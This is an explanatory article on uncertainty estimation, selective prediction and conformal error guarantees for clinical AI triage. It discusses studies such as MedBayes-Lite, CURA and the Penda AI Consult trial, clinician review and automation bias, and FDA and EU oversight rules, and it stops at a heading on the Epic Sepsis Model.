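$$u(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. Anna and Ben both get 0.80 because the formula uses only the probability, which is 24% for both. Entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether the 24% is well supported or a guess.

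### Answering only some cases

In selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence reaches a cut-off $\tau$ and passes on the other cases. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If $c_i$ is the confidence in case $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau] \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

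Suppose we rank a model's ten answers from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. If the model answers every case, it is wrong 30% of the time. If it answers only the eight most confident cases, it is wrong 25% of the time, and if it answers only the top four, it makes no errors. Plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of cases answered, gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve is better. If the three errors had been the three most confident answers, the overall error rate would still be 30%, but the top four answers would be wrong 75% of the time, so abstaining on the less confident cases would increase the error rate.

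The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model can become much better calibrated without getting better at choosing which cases to pass on.

This happened in *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025). The team took existing medical language models and added Monte Carlo dropout, a confidence cut-off and temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. They tested the result on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with no patients involved. These are the results for one model on 3,683 questions, with a confidence cut-off of 0.7:

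| | Expected calibration error | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.255 | 54% | 57% | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.081 | 22% | 72% | 0.375 |
| Monte Carlo dropout only | 0.087 | 20% | 72% | 0.392 |
| MedBayes-Lite | 0.023 | 10% | 82% | 0.392 |

The calibration error fell by about nine tenths, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 57% to 82%. But the risk-coverage curves nearly coincide, so raising the original model's cut-off until it answered 10% of the questions would have given about the same accuracy. Hossain and colleagues report this, and also that temperature scaling achieves most of the calibration gain with much less computing. On another set of questions, deep ensembles did improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

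The team then tried the same model on a different medical exam, where the original made confident errors on about 21% of the questions in high-severity categories. MedBayes-Lite cut this to 0.2%, almost entirely by not answering. It answered only 2.6% of the questions and got 54% of those right.

### CURA and false reassurance

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested uncertainty estimates using discharge summaries from one American medical centre. They predicted five outcomes, including death within 7 days of leaving hospital, which followed 0.88% of about 323,000 stays. For each outcome, they trained a medical language model, BioGPT, and then a set of 32 small classifiers on top of it. They trained the classifiers with two extra penalties, one for confident errors and one that pulls each patient's estimate towards the event rate among the most similar patients in the training data.

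For death within 7 days, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.892, the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015, and the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.008 to 0.002. But the improved probabilities are probably still quite inaccurate. Under the usual Brier formula, giving every patient the average risk of 0.88% would score about 0.009, which is better than 0.015.

The study's main safety measure is the false reassurance rate, the share of patients with the bad outcome whose predicted risk and entropy were both below 0.1. The model had classed these patients as safe with high confidence. CURA had the lowest rate in four of the five tasks, and Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower rate for in-hospital death.

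Entropy is below 0.1 only when the predicted risk is below about 1.3% or above 98.7%, so the "safe" patients are those with a predicted risk under about 1.3%. A useless model that gave everyone a risk of 2% would have a false reassurance rate of zero, because it would class nobody as safe.

A second analysis avoids this problem by fixing the share of patients that the model handles alone. Wang and colleagues sorted patients by entropy, let the model handle those with the lowest entropy, and counted the missed events per 1,000 patients handled. If the model handled patients chosen at random, it would miss about 9 deaths per 1,000. CURA missed fewer than the other methods over most of the range. Since entropy here depends only on the predicted risk, this gain comes from ranking patients better by risk and isn't evidence that the model can recognise cases like Ben's. The analysis is also retrospective,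 and no clinic has handled patients this way.

### Conformal prediction

Selective prediction leaves open where to put the cut-off. Conformal prediction sets it from past cases so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. Majlatow, Shakil and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring in Healthcare*, use the commonest version to predict which sepsis patients will need intensive care. It works like this:

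1. Train the model on one group of patients and set aside another group of $n$ patients with known outcomes, the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration patient an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Sort the error scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the clinic will accept. Call it $q$.
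4. For a new patient, keep every answer whose error score would be $q$ or less.

With 99 calibration patients and an accepted error rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th lowest score. Suppose $q$ is 0.7. The set of answers then includes "ill" if the probability of illness is at least 30%, and "well" if that probability is at most 70%. A patient with a 12% probability of illness gets the single answer "well". A patient with a 50% probability gets both answers, and the clinic passes the case to a person.

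The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient resembles the 99 earlier ones, their error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions when ranked among the earlier scores. It falls in the first 90 positions 90% of the time, and the prediction set then includes the true answer. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order in which the patients arrived carries no information. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but an inaccurate model will answer "both" very often.

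Clinicians can also find the answers simpler to use than probabilities. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), an early proposal to use the method for ruling out urgent conditions, includes interviews with four clinicians. One didn't want to choose between 83% and 87% and asked, "Is it good enough or is it not?"

But a 90% guarantee applies to all patients together, so fewer than 90% of the single answers may be right. Suppose a model gives both possible answers for 500 of 1,000 patients, which always include the true one, and a single answer for the other 500, and 100 of those single answers are wrong. The true answer is in the set for 900 of the 1,000 patients, which meets the guarantee, yet one single answer in five is wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) makes this criticism of several studies and recommends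 selective prediction with its own guarantee wherever the clinic will act on the single answers.

The standard guarantee is even weaker for a rare disease. In the clinic with 100 ill people among 1,000, a tool that answered "well" for everyone would meet a 90% guarantee. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* gives the general rule. If a share $\pi$ of patients are ill, a guarantee of $1-\alpha$ for all patients ensures only that the tool keeps "ill" as an answer for a share

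$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

of the ill ones. Among the lung cancer patients in the audit, about 23% had the event that the model predicts, so a 90% guarantee overall promised only 56% for them.

### A limit on missed cases

The remedy is to calibrate on ill patients alone. Suppose a clinic wants to miss at most 5% of ill patients and has scores for 99 past patients who turned out to be ill. It sets the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score and flags everyone at or above it. A new ill patient is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 and falls below the cut-off only by ranking in the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

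The clinic sets its cut-off at the score in position $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$ from the bottom, where $n$ is the number of past ill patients and $\alpha$ is the limit on the share of ill patients missed. With 19 past ill patients and a 5% limit, that is the lowest score. With 18, even the lowest score is too high a cut-off, because a new ill patient would fall below it 1 time in 19, or 5.3%, so the clinic would have to flag everyone to stay within the limit. A 1% limit needs at least 99 past ill patients. The test group for SIGMA, the depression model, had 21 people at or above the questionnaire's cut-off, so a 5% limit on missing such people would depend on the score of the lowest-rated one.

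Conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of harm. *RetinaGuard* (2026) uses it to decide which retinal scans a program may clear without review. For $n$ past cases, with $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ the share of them that a cut-off $\lambda$ would have got dangerously wrong, the program accepts as many cases as it can while

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra term counts as one imaginary patient for whom the tool fails. With 99 ill patients and a 5% limit on misses, the tool can have missed at most four of them, which gives the same cut-off as before. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) uses the same method to lengthen a list of possible diagnoses until the rate of missed diagnoses is within the limit.

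The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration groups a clinic might have collected. With 99 ill patients, about one clinic in twenty would get a cut-off that misses more than 9% of ill patients. A clinic that wants to be 95% sure of staying under 5% must use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, and it needs at least 59 past ill patients to set such a cut-off.

It also matters what the 5% is a share of. The imaginary clinic's tool missed 40 people, who were 4% of everyone assessed, 4.7% of those not flagged and 40% of those who were ill. The tool would pass a 5% limit on either of the first two shares but fail a 5% limit on the third. RetinaGuard's limit applies to the share of all patients.

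### From head scans to heart alarms

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, were the first to test this kind of guarantee on a large set of routine hospital scans. They started with a model that Massachusetts General Hospital had built to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans, which also picked up tumours and other serious abnormalities. They used 3,000 past scans to set two cut-offs, aiming for at least 90% of the high-risk group to be abnormal and at least 95% of the low-risk group to be normal. Scans between the cut-offs got no answer.

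The model gave no answer on 14% of scans. Its two cut-offs caused 8 false positives, 5% of the scans it flagged as high-risk. A single cut-off with the same 95% target for the low-risk group would have caused 233, or 45%. These percentages imply that the two cut-offs flagged about 160 scans instead of about 520, and that about 130 of the scans no longer flagged were truly abnormal.

The guarantee for the low-risk group then failed on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. Only 87% to 94% of the low-risk scans were normal, depending on the method. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame the calibration labels, which came from routine radiology reports and had probably missed some abnormalities. All the scans came from the same hospital, so a guarantee can fail without any change of site.

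The lung cancer audit tested a similar triage rule in 2026 and found a trade-off that did not show in the overall figures. When the analysts calibrated on all patients together, correcting for prevalence reduced the number of cases for review, but partly because the rule released from review some patients who later had the event. When they calibrated separately on patients who had the event, nearly everyone went back to review, because there were too few such patients to support a cut-off.

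*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports a better result from a larger data set of 5,037 intensive care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false. The program could keep an alarm, silence it or pass it to staff, and the aim was to be 95% confident that at most 5% of silenced alarms were genuine. After calibration on 1,661 labelled alarms, it silenced 74.8% of the false alarms in the test set and 1.5% of the genuine ones.

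The limit here applies to the silenced alarms, and a looser limit silences more genuine alarms than it seems to. In a larger analysis, a 5% limit silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%), while a 10% limit silenced 690 (16%).

Searching for the best cut-off also increases the evidence needed. If Syed and Yasaei had fixed one cut-off in advance, 59 silenced alarms with no genuine one among them would have been enough to certify the 5% limit. But their full search covered 885 combinations of settings, and each extra combination is another chance to pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the number needed to 191. They could hardly ever certify a 2% limit.

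They also trained a separate score for how reliable the heart signal was, and let the program silence an alarm only when that score was high enough. This version silenced 70.4% of the false alarms, compared with 74.8% for the version that used only the probability, and both lost the same share of genuine alarms. Along with the CURA and MedBayes-Lite results, this suggests that a separate estimate of uncertainty often adds little to a good risk estimate, at least for patients like those in the calibration set.

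### Averages, subgroups and changing patients

All of these guarantees are averages, so the errors can concentrate in one group. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) found this in programs that outline lesions on skin photographs and breast ultrasound. The warnings met their overall target but missed about a third of the errors far from the predicted outline. Calibrating separately near the outline and away from it brought both groups close to the target but produced more warnings.

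A hospital can do the same for groups of patients if each group is large enough. A 5% limit on missed cases needs at least 19 past ill patients in every group, so the clinic with 100 ill patients can't split them evenly into ten groups by age and sex.

The guarantees also assume that new patients resemble the calibration patients. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) describes a skin lesion model whose sets of answers contained the right one 90.4% of the time on familiar images and 84.2% on images from another source. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) describes a pancreatic tumour classifier whose sets were designed to contain the right answer 95% of the time but did so only about 85% of the time in a different group of patients, even after a correction meant for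 such changes.

Defenders of the method answer that the new hospital should recalibrate, which doesn't require retraining the model. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026), recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new source brought results back to 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. The lesion-outlining team needed only 100 images. This is a good answer when experts can label images in a few days, but a much weaker one when the outcome takes two years to appear.

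Even the right number of labels can mislead if they aren't independent. The 5,037 heart alarms came from 2,260 recordings, and alarms from one recording come from the same patient and device. Syed and Yasaei found that this didn't change their results, but they couldn't group the alarms by patient because the data don't identify patients. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) avoids the problem by counting each patient once, however many coughs they recorded.

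### Confident errors

Abstaining when confidence is low can't catch errors made with high confidence. When Hossain and colleagues altered numbers in exam questions, such as lab values and vital signs, their system's average confidence hardly changed. A clinic would want a tool to stop at an error like a mistyped potassium level. They also asked a small language model the same question several times and treated agreement among its answers as confidence. This failed because the model often gave the same wrong answer each time. On one set of questions, 36% of its answers were confident errors in high-severity categories.

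A limit on missed cases handles confident errors better than a confidence cut-off does. The calibration set includes past ill patients whom the model confidently rated healthy, and their low scores reduce the score at which the clinic flags a patient. If there are many of them, the clinic will have to flag a large share of its patients, but it will still keep to the limit.

### Who sees the patients the model passes on

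The most practical objection is that abstention moves work to staff. On familiar images, the skin lesion model handled 32% of cases without staff review and was right in about 98% of them. On images from the other source, it handled 11.5% and was right in about 93%. Deferring more cases is a reasonable response to unfamiliar images, but staff would have about 209 more patients to review out of every 1,000. A service that had cut staff because it expected the model to handle 32% of cases would have too few people to do the extra reviews.

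Counting only abstentions also understates the work left for clinicians. Angelopoulos and colleagues report a 14% abstention rate, but a radiologist must also read the scans the model flags as high-risk. The lung cancer audit uses a fairer measure, counting every patient as reviewed unless the tool releases them.

Developers can reduce the burden by improving the model, since a better model needs fewer flags to stay within the same limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the limit on missed tissue into the training of a tumour-outlining model, which cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average. Where staff already see every patient, any case the model can safely handle saves them work, even if it handles only one in nine. Whether the cases passed to clinicians are any safer depends on how well those clinicians decide.

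## The view that a clinician's review is the main safeguard

A person takes over when a model abstains and is usually meant to look more closely when it flags a case. Many clinicians think this review protects patients more than any property of the severity score does.

People who hold this view have good reasons. A clinician can ask about things that nobody typed into the record. A man who scores 9 on a depression questionnaire may admit, when a doctor asks him, that he played down two of his answers, which a model that receives only the score can't detect. Clinicians can also catch errors that nobody planned for. Recalibration corrects wrong probabilities and a conformal limit holds down the share of missed cases, but each handles only the kind of error it was designed for. A doctor who reads a potassium level that should have killed the patient she is examining can guess that someone mistyped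 it.

A doctor is also accountable in ways that software is not. Patients can sue her, a licensing board can stop her from practising, and she has to explain her decision to the person it affects.

Software can also check a clinician's decisions for mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in Nairobi, where a clinical officer named Njeri saw an infant. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. Njeri's employer, Penda Health, uses AI Consult, a tool that analyses what clinicians enter in the patient's record and warns them about possible errors. Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, the sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The software could not have heard the murmur, but she credits it with helping her catch the problem: "That's something I would have missed on any other day."

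### Which patients the reviewer sees

Review can't help a patient who never reaches the reviewer. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, the tool flags 150 people, of whom 60 are ill, and leaves 40 ill people unflagged. The cheapest arrangement is for a clinician to review the 150. However good the clinician is, this can't recover a single one of the 40 missed patients, because none of them is among the 150. A perfect reviewer would confirm the 60 ill people and send the 90 well ones home. A real reviewer will also send home some ill people whom the tool had caught. If the reviewer recognises a share $\text{Se}_{\text{review}}$ of the ill people they see, the combined sensitivity is

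$$\text{Se} = \text{Se}_{\text{tool}} \times \text{Se}_{\text{review}}$$

and this can never be higher than the tool's own.

Suppose that the clinician, working alone, recognises 80% of ill people and correctly clears 90% of well people, and that the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The possible designs then compare like this:

| Design | Patients reviewed | Missed cases | False alarms |
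|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the flags, no review | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Review flagged patients, perfect clinician | 150 | 40 | 0 |
| Review flagged patients, real clinician | 150 | 52 | 9 |
| Clinician decides on everyone, without the tool | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Independent second reading, act if either flags | 1,000 | 8 | 171 |

In an independent second reading, the clinician assesses every patient before seeing the tool's answer. The clinician catches 32 of the 40 cases the tool misses, but the clinic also has to deal with false alarms from both the clinician and the tool. It could ask another clinician to settle the 206 disagreements.

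Assuming that the tool's and the clinician's mistakes are unrelated makes this last design look better than it is. Someone who says little in an interview is hard for a model to assess and probably hard for a clinician too. If the clinician recognised only half of the 40 people the tool missed, 20 would still go home.

A clinic can also review patients about whom the tool is unsure, as well as those it flags, as abstaining models are meant to allow. The number of missed cases this catches depends on how many lie near the cut-off. With the PHQ-9 questionnaire and a cut-off of 10, the clinic would miss 19 of its 100 ill people. If it also reviewed everyone who scored 5 to 9, it would reach 13 of those 19 and review 261 more people who are not ill. The other six scored below 5, so the clinic would have no reason to think their cases uncertain.

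At ten minutes a patient, reviewing 150 flagged patients takes 25 hours, and reviewing all 1,000 screened takes about 167. An emergency department can review everyone because a nurse sees every patient anyway. A depression screening service often wants a tool because it can't interview everyone. If its clinicians review only the flagged patients, they can prevent needless treatment, but avoiding missed cases depends entirely on the tool's sensitivity.

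### Trusting the tool too much and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, may keep even a clinician who sees every patient from really reviewing every case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to.

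Errors of omission wear away the benefit of reviewing everyone. Suppose the clinician sees the tool's answer first and, for a share $a$ of the unflagged patients, takes the missing flag as settling the matter. Of the 40 people the tool missed, the number who still go home is

$$40 \times \left[a + 0.2\,(1-a)\right]$$

If the clinician never defers to the tool ($a = 0$), this is 8. It rises to 16 if the clinician defers for a quarter of unflagged patients, and to 24 if they defer for half. A clinic can guard against such deference by having clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its answer, though it then loses any time the tool would have saved.

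Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. Staff who get many alerts, most of them false, start to dismiss them or respond late. Six in ten of the clinic's flags are false alarms, and about nine in ten would be in a setting where only 2% of patients are ill. Dismissing such alerts is right most of the time, so it becomes a habit. The same person can easily have both problems, trusting the tool when it doesn't flag a patient and doubting it when it does.

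Useful evidence on how clinicians treat good and bad advice in live care comes from a randomised trial of AI Consult, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. An expert panel examined 1,000 of its red alerts, the most serious warnings, rated the advice in each, and looked at what the clinical officer did next:

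| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Officer followed it fully | Followed it in part | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

The officers exercised judgement, rejecting bad advice almost twice as often as good advice. But they followed bad advice in full about as often as good advice, one time in five. With only 42 pieces of bad advice, both comparisons are rough.

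The officers' more common mistake was rejecting good advice. The panel thought they were justified in 180 of the 195 cases where they followed the advice fully, but in only 18 of the 232 where they rejected it. On these alerts, the panel would have agreed with the officers more often if they had always followed the tool's advice, which weakens the case for treating the clinician's review as the main safeguard.

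The tool raises a red alert when it detects a problem in what the officer wrote, so the sample leaves out every consultation in which the officer made a mistake that the tool missed. An officer may also have had a reason for refusing the advice that the panel did not know about, for example that the patient could not pay for a test. The figures don't show whether officers were tired of alerts, short of time or unconvinced. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably give bad advice less often. Each refusal would then be more likely to be a mistake, and the remaining errors would be harder to spot.

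*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad survey of the field, says a clinician's review is only nominal when clinicians can't reliably detect the AI's errors, lack the time to question its output, or get too many recommendations. It also recommends closer oversight of diagnosis and treatment than of paperwork, which staff might only need to audit afterwards.

### What to show the reviewer

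Vendors commonly tell clinicians how accurate a tool is overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways to tell users how well an AI performs. Stating the overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but telling people how the AI had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

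Suppose a clinic's tool is right about 87% of patients. That figure doesn't help a clinician decide whether to doubt the tool about a particular patient it hasn't flagged. If the screen instead showed that the tool had left 50 similar patients unflagged in the past year and that 11 of them turned out to be ill, the clinician would know to examine this patient more closely.

The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this to mean that people learn when to trust a tool more from seeing its record than from having it explained to them. A controlled study leaves out much of clinical work, including the pressure of waiting patients, so the size of the benefit in a hospital is an open question.

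Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts mostly wanted to supply technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routine. Some clinicians had learned how a tool tended to behave by experimenting with it.

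Radiology researchers have made a more specific proposal, which is to print two local error rates beside each severity score. Radiologists often get scores from several AI products, and a 3 from one product may not mean the same as a 3 from another, or from the same product after an update. The two rates are the false omission rate, which is 4.7% for the clinic's tool, and the false discovery rate (the share of flagged patients who are well), which is 60%.

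A hospital has to calculate both rates from its own patients, because they change with prevalence. To calculate the false omission rate, it has to find out what happened to some of the patients it did not flag.

A single rate for everyone below the cut-off still hides differences between them. With the PHQ-9 and a cut-off of 10, 2.5% of the clinic's unflagged patients would be ill, but the rate would be 4.7% among those who scored 5 to 9 and 1.2% among those who scored 0 to 4. Showing the reviewer the rate for the patient's own band would be much closer to giving them the performance on similar cases, which helped in the study by Gurney and colleagues. The radiology researchers have designed an experiment to test their idea, in which radiologists would read the same images twice, once with the scores alone and once with the error rates added.

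### What happens to patients

Few clinical AI tools have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

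In the Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, giving 52 AI Consult and leaving 51 with the ordinary record system. The officers saw 9,691 consenting patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were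 90 and 585. In absolute terms, the estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The tool did improve what the officers wrote down. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had the tool. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same network, which was not randomised in this way, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

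Several things may explain why better decisions didn't lead to fewer treatment failures. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The trial also left out patients who needed emergency care, and Penda already audited its clinicians regularly. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The refusals must matter as well, because advice that the officer doesn't take can't prevent a treatment failure.

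The trial found no sign that the tool harmed anyone, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, against 4 cents to run the model. Because both groups of patients saw a clinician, the trial can show what the software adds to a clinician's judgement, but not how much protection a clinician adds when the software is used.

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied a tool that recommends a triage level before a nurse makes the decision. It estimates each emergency patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends one of the two most urgent of five levels. Otherwise, it uses the risk of admission to help choose among the other three. The nurse sees the recommended level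 within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and may choose another.

The team compared 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system, from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each introduced the tool. With the tool, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and 39.7% in the middle level, down from 48.8%. The two most urgent levels had about 25% of patients, down from 27%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the team attributes about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without more staff or space.

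Much of this gain in speed came from rating more people as less urgent. That helps only if the ratings are right, since a seriously ill person sent to the fast track is a missed case. Levin and colleagues measured time, visits and money, so their results don't show how often nurses corrected ratings that were too low. The comparison has no control group, and it covers 2021 to 2023, when the pandemic was changing emergency care. Four of the eight researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher or Radiometer.

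A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals tested whether nurses' predictions of which emergency patients would be admitted could improve on a model's. More than 500 nurses assessed nearly 50,000 visits, and the model was trained on over a million earlier ones, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and the model 70.8%, the medical reference service epocrates reports. The model's overall accuracy was also higher, at 85.4% against 81.6%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

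This counts against the claim that a human reviewer always contributes something, but only in a narrow setting. Nurses made their predictions at triage, after a brief look at the patient, with little information that the model lacked. Admission is also easier to predict from routine data than, say, a heart murmur that nobody has listened for.

### How the rules rely on the reviewer

American law makes the clinician's review part of the definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about the patient or with sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so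 that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's nonbinding January 2026 guidance explains how makers can meet the last condition. They should name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

The FDA doesn't think anyone can independently review a recommendation in an emergency, because there is too little time and automation bias grows under pressure. It therefore treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a medical device. Under its guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that estimates someone's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it does for an otherwise identical program that estimates the risk for the next 24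 hours. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't defined which decisions are "time critical".

The FDA's definition of a device separates depression tools in odd ways. The FDA treats a program that diagnoses bronchitis from recorded coughs or sentences as a device. By the same reasoning, SIGMA would probably be one because it uses voice and facial movement as well as words, even though nearly all its useful information came from the words. A similar model that used only written notes might not be. In another FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments for a particular patient is a device if the clinician can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which of them best match the patient.

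The review condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a company could meet it with clear, honest documentation that no clinician ever opens. Software that meets all four conditions escapes device regulation on the grounds that a clinician will check it, so if the clinician doesn't, the patient may have no other protection. The FDA also asks for overall validation results, which are close to the kind of information that did not help in the study by Gurney and colleagues. Its request that makers identify patient groups in whom the tool is untested or erratic is more promising.

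Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override or stop a system and to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties take effect in stages, and apply to AI in medical devices later than to most other high-risk uses.

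### After the launch

If a clinician's review is the main safeguard, a hospital needs to know whether that review still works a year after the tool arrives. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a literature review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. That goes further than the evidence, since a hospital may have arrangements that its researchers didn't write up. Even so, if clinicians' oversight is what makes these tools safe, it is strange that none of the 12 studies reported it.

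It is also unclear who would have to act on the findings of such oversight. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the unclear division of responsibility for buying, validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. The law still applies, but legal liability, professional duty, hospital governance and regulation are separate, and one can be in place without the others. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied reported little legal or organisational support when a tool was uncertain or wrong.

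The reviewing doctor's limited control weakens the argument from responsibility. A court can hold her liable for a missed case, but she usually can't change the threshold, recalibrate the model or hire another reviewer. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that a new American Medical Association brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in dividing responsibility this way.

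A hospital can easily monitor how often clinicians override the tool, but the rate alone doesn't show how well they are checking it. If they override 2% of recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the clinicians may have stopped checking. Penda's officers rejected 23% of the red alerts, which might have looked like healthy independence, but a panel reviewed the cases and disagreed with most of the refusals. A hospital could have a few colleagues review a small random sample of cases in the same way every month.

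Disagreements between clinician and tool are another good place to look for errors, because at least one of the two must be wrong. A National Health Service trust in Britain studied such cases while rolling out an AI system for detecting fractures, and its staff used what they learned in a checklist for other hospitals, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*. But studying disagreements can't reveal fractures that both the radiologist and the software overlook.

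## Who is missed, and how a hospital can find out

If the radiologist and the software both overlook a fracture, the hospital may not learn of it until the patient comes back in pain. All five views depend on knowing about cases like this. A developer can measure average error only on people with a recorded real score, and a calibration plot needs outcomes for patients at low predicted risk. A conformal limit on missed cases covers only the kinds of ill patient in the calibration set. If the hospital drew that set from its own diagnoses, the limit applies only to illness that doctors recognised. An analyst can work out a tool's net benefit from the flagged patients alone, but needs the total number of ill people to compare it with reviewing everyone. A clinician who reviews only flagged patients doesn't see the ill patients the tool failed to flag.

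People disagree about whether a hospital can find out which patients are missed. Someone who relies on probabilities, thresholds or error limits can treat this as a sampling problem that takes a known amount of work. A sceptic can answer that the record of who was ill comes from the same doctors and tests that overlooked some patients. The case of a widely used sepsis alert supports both views.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

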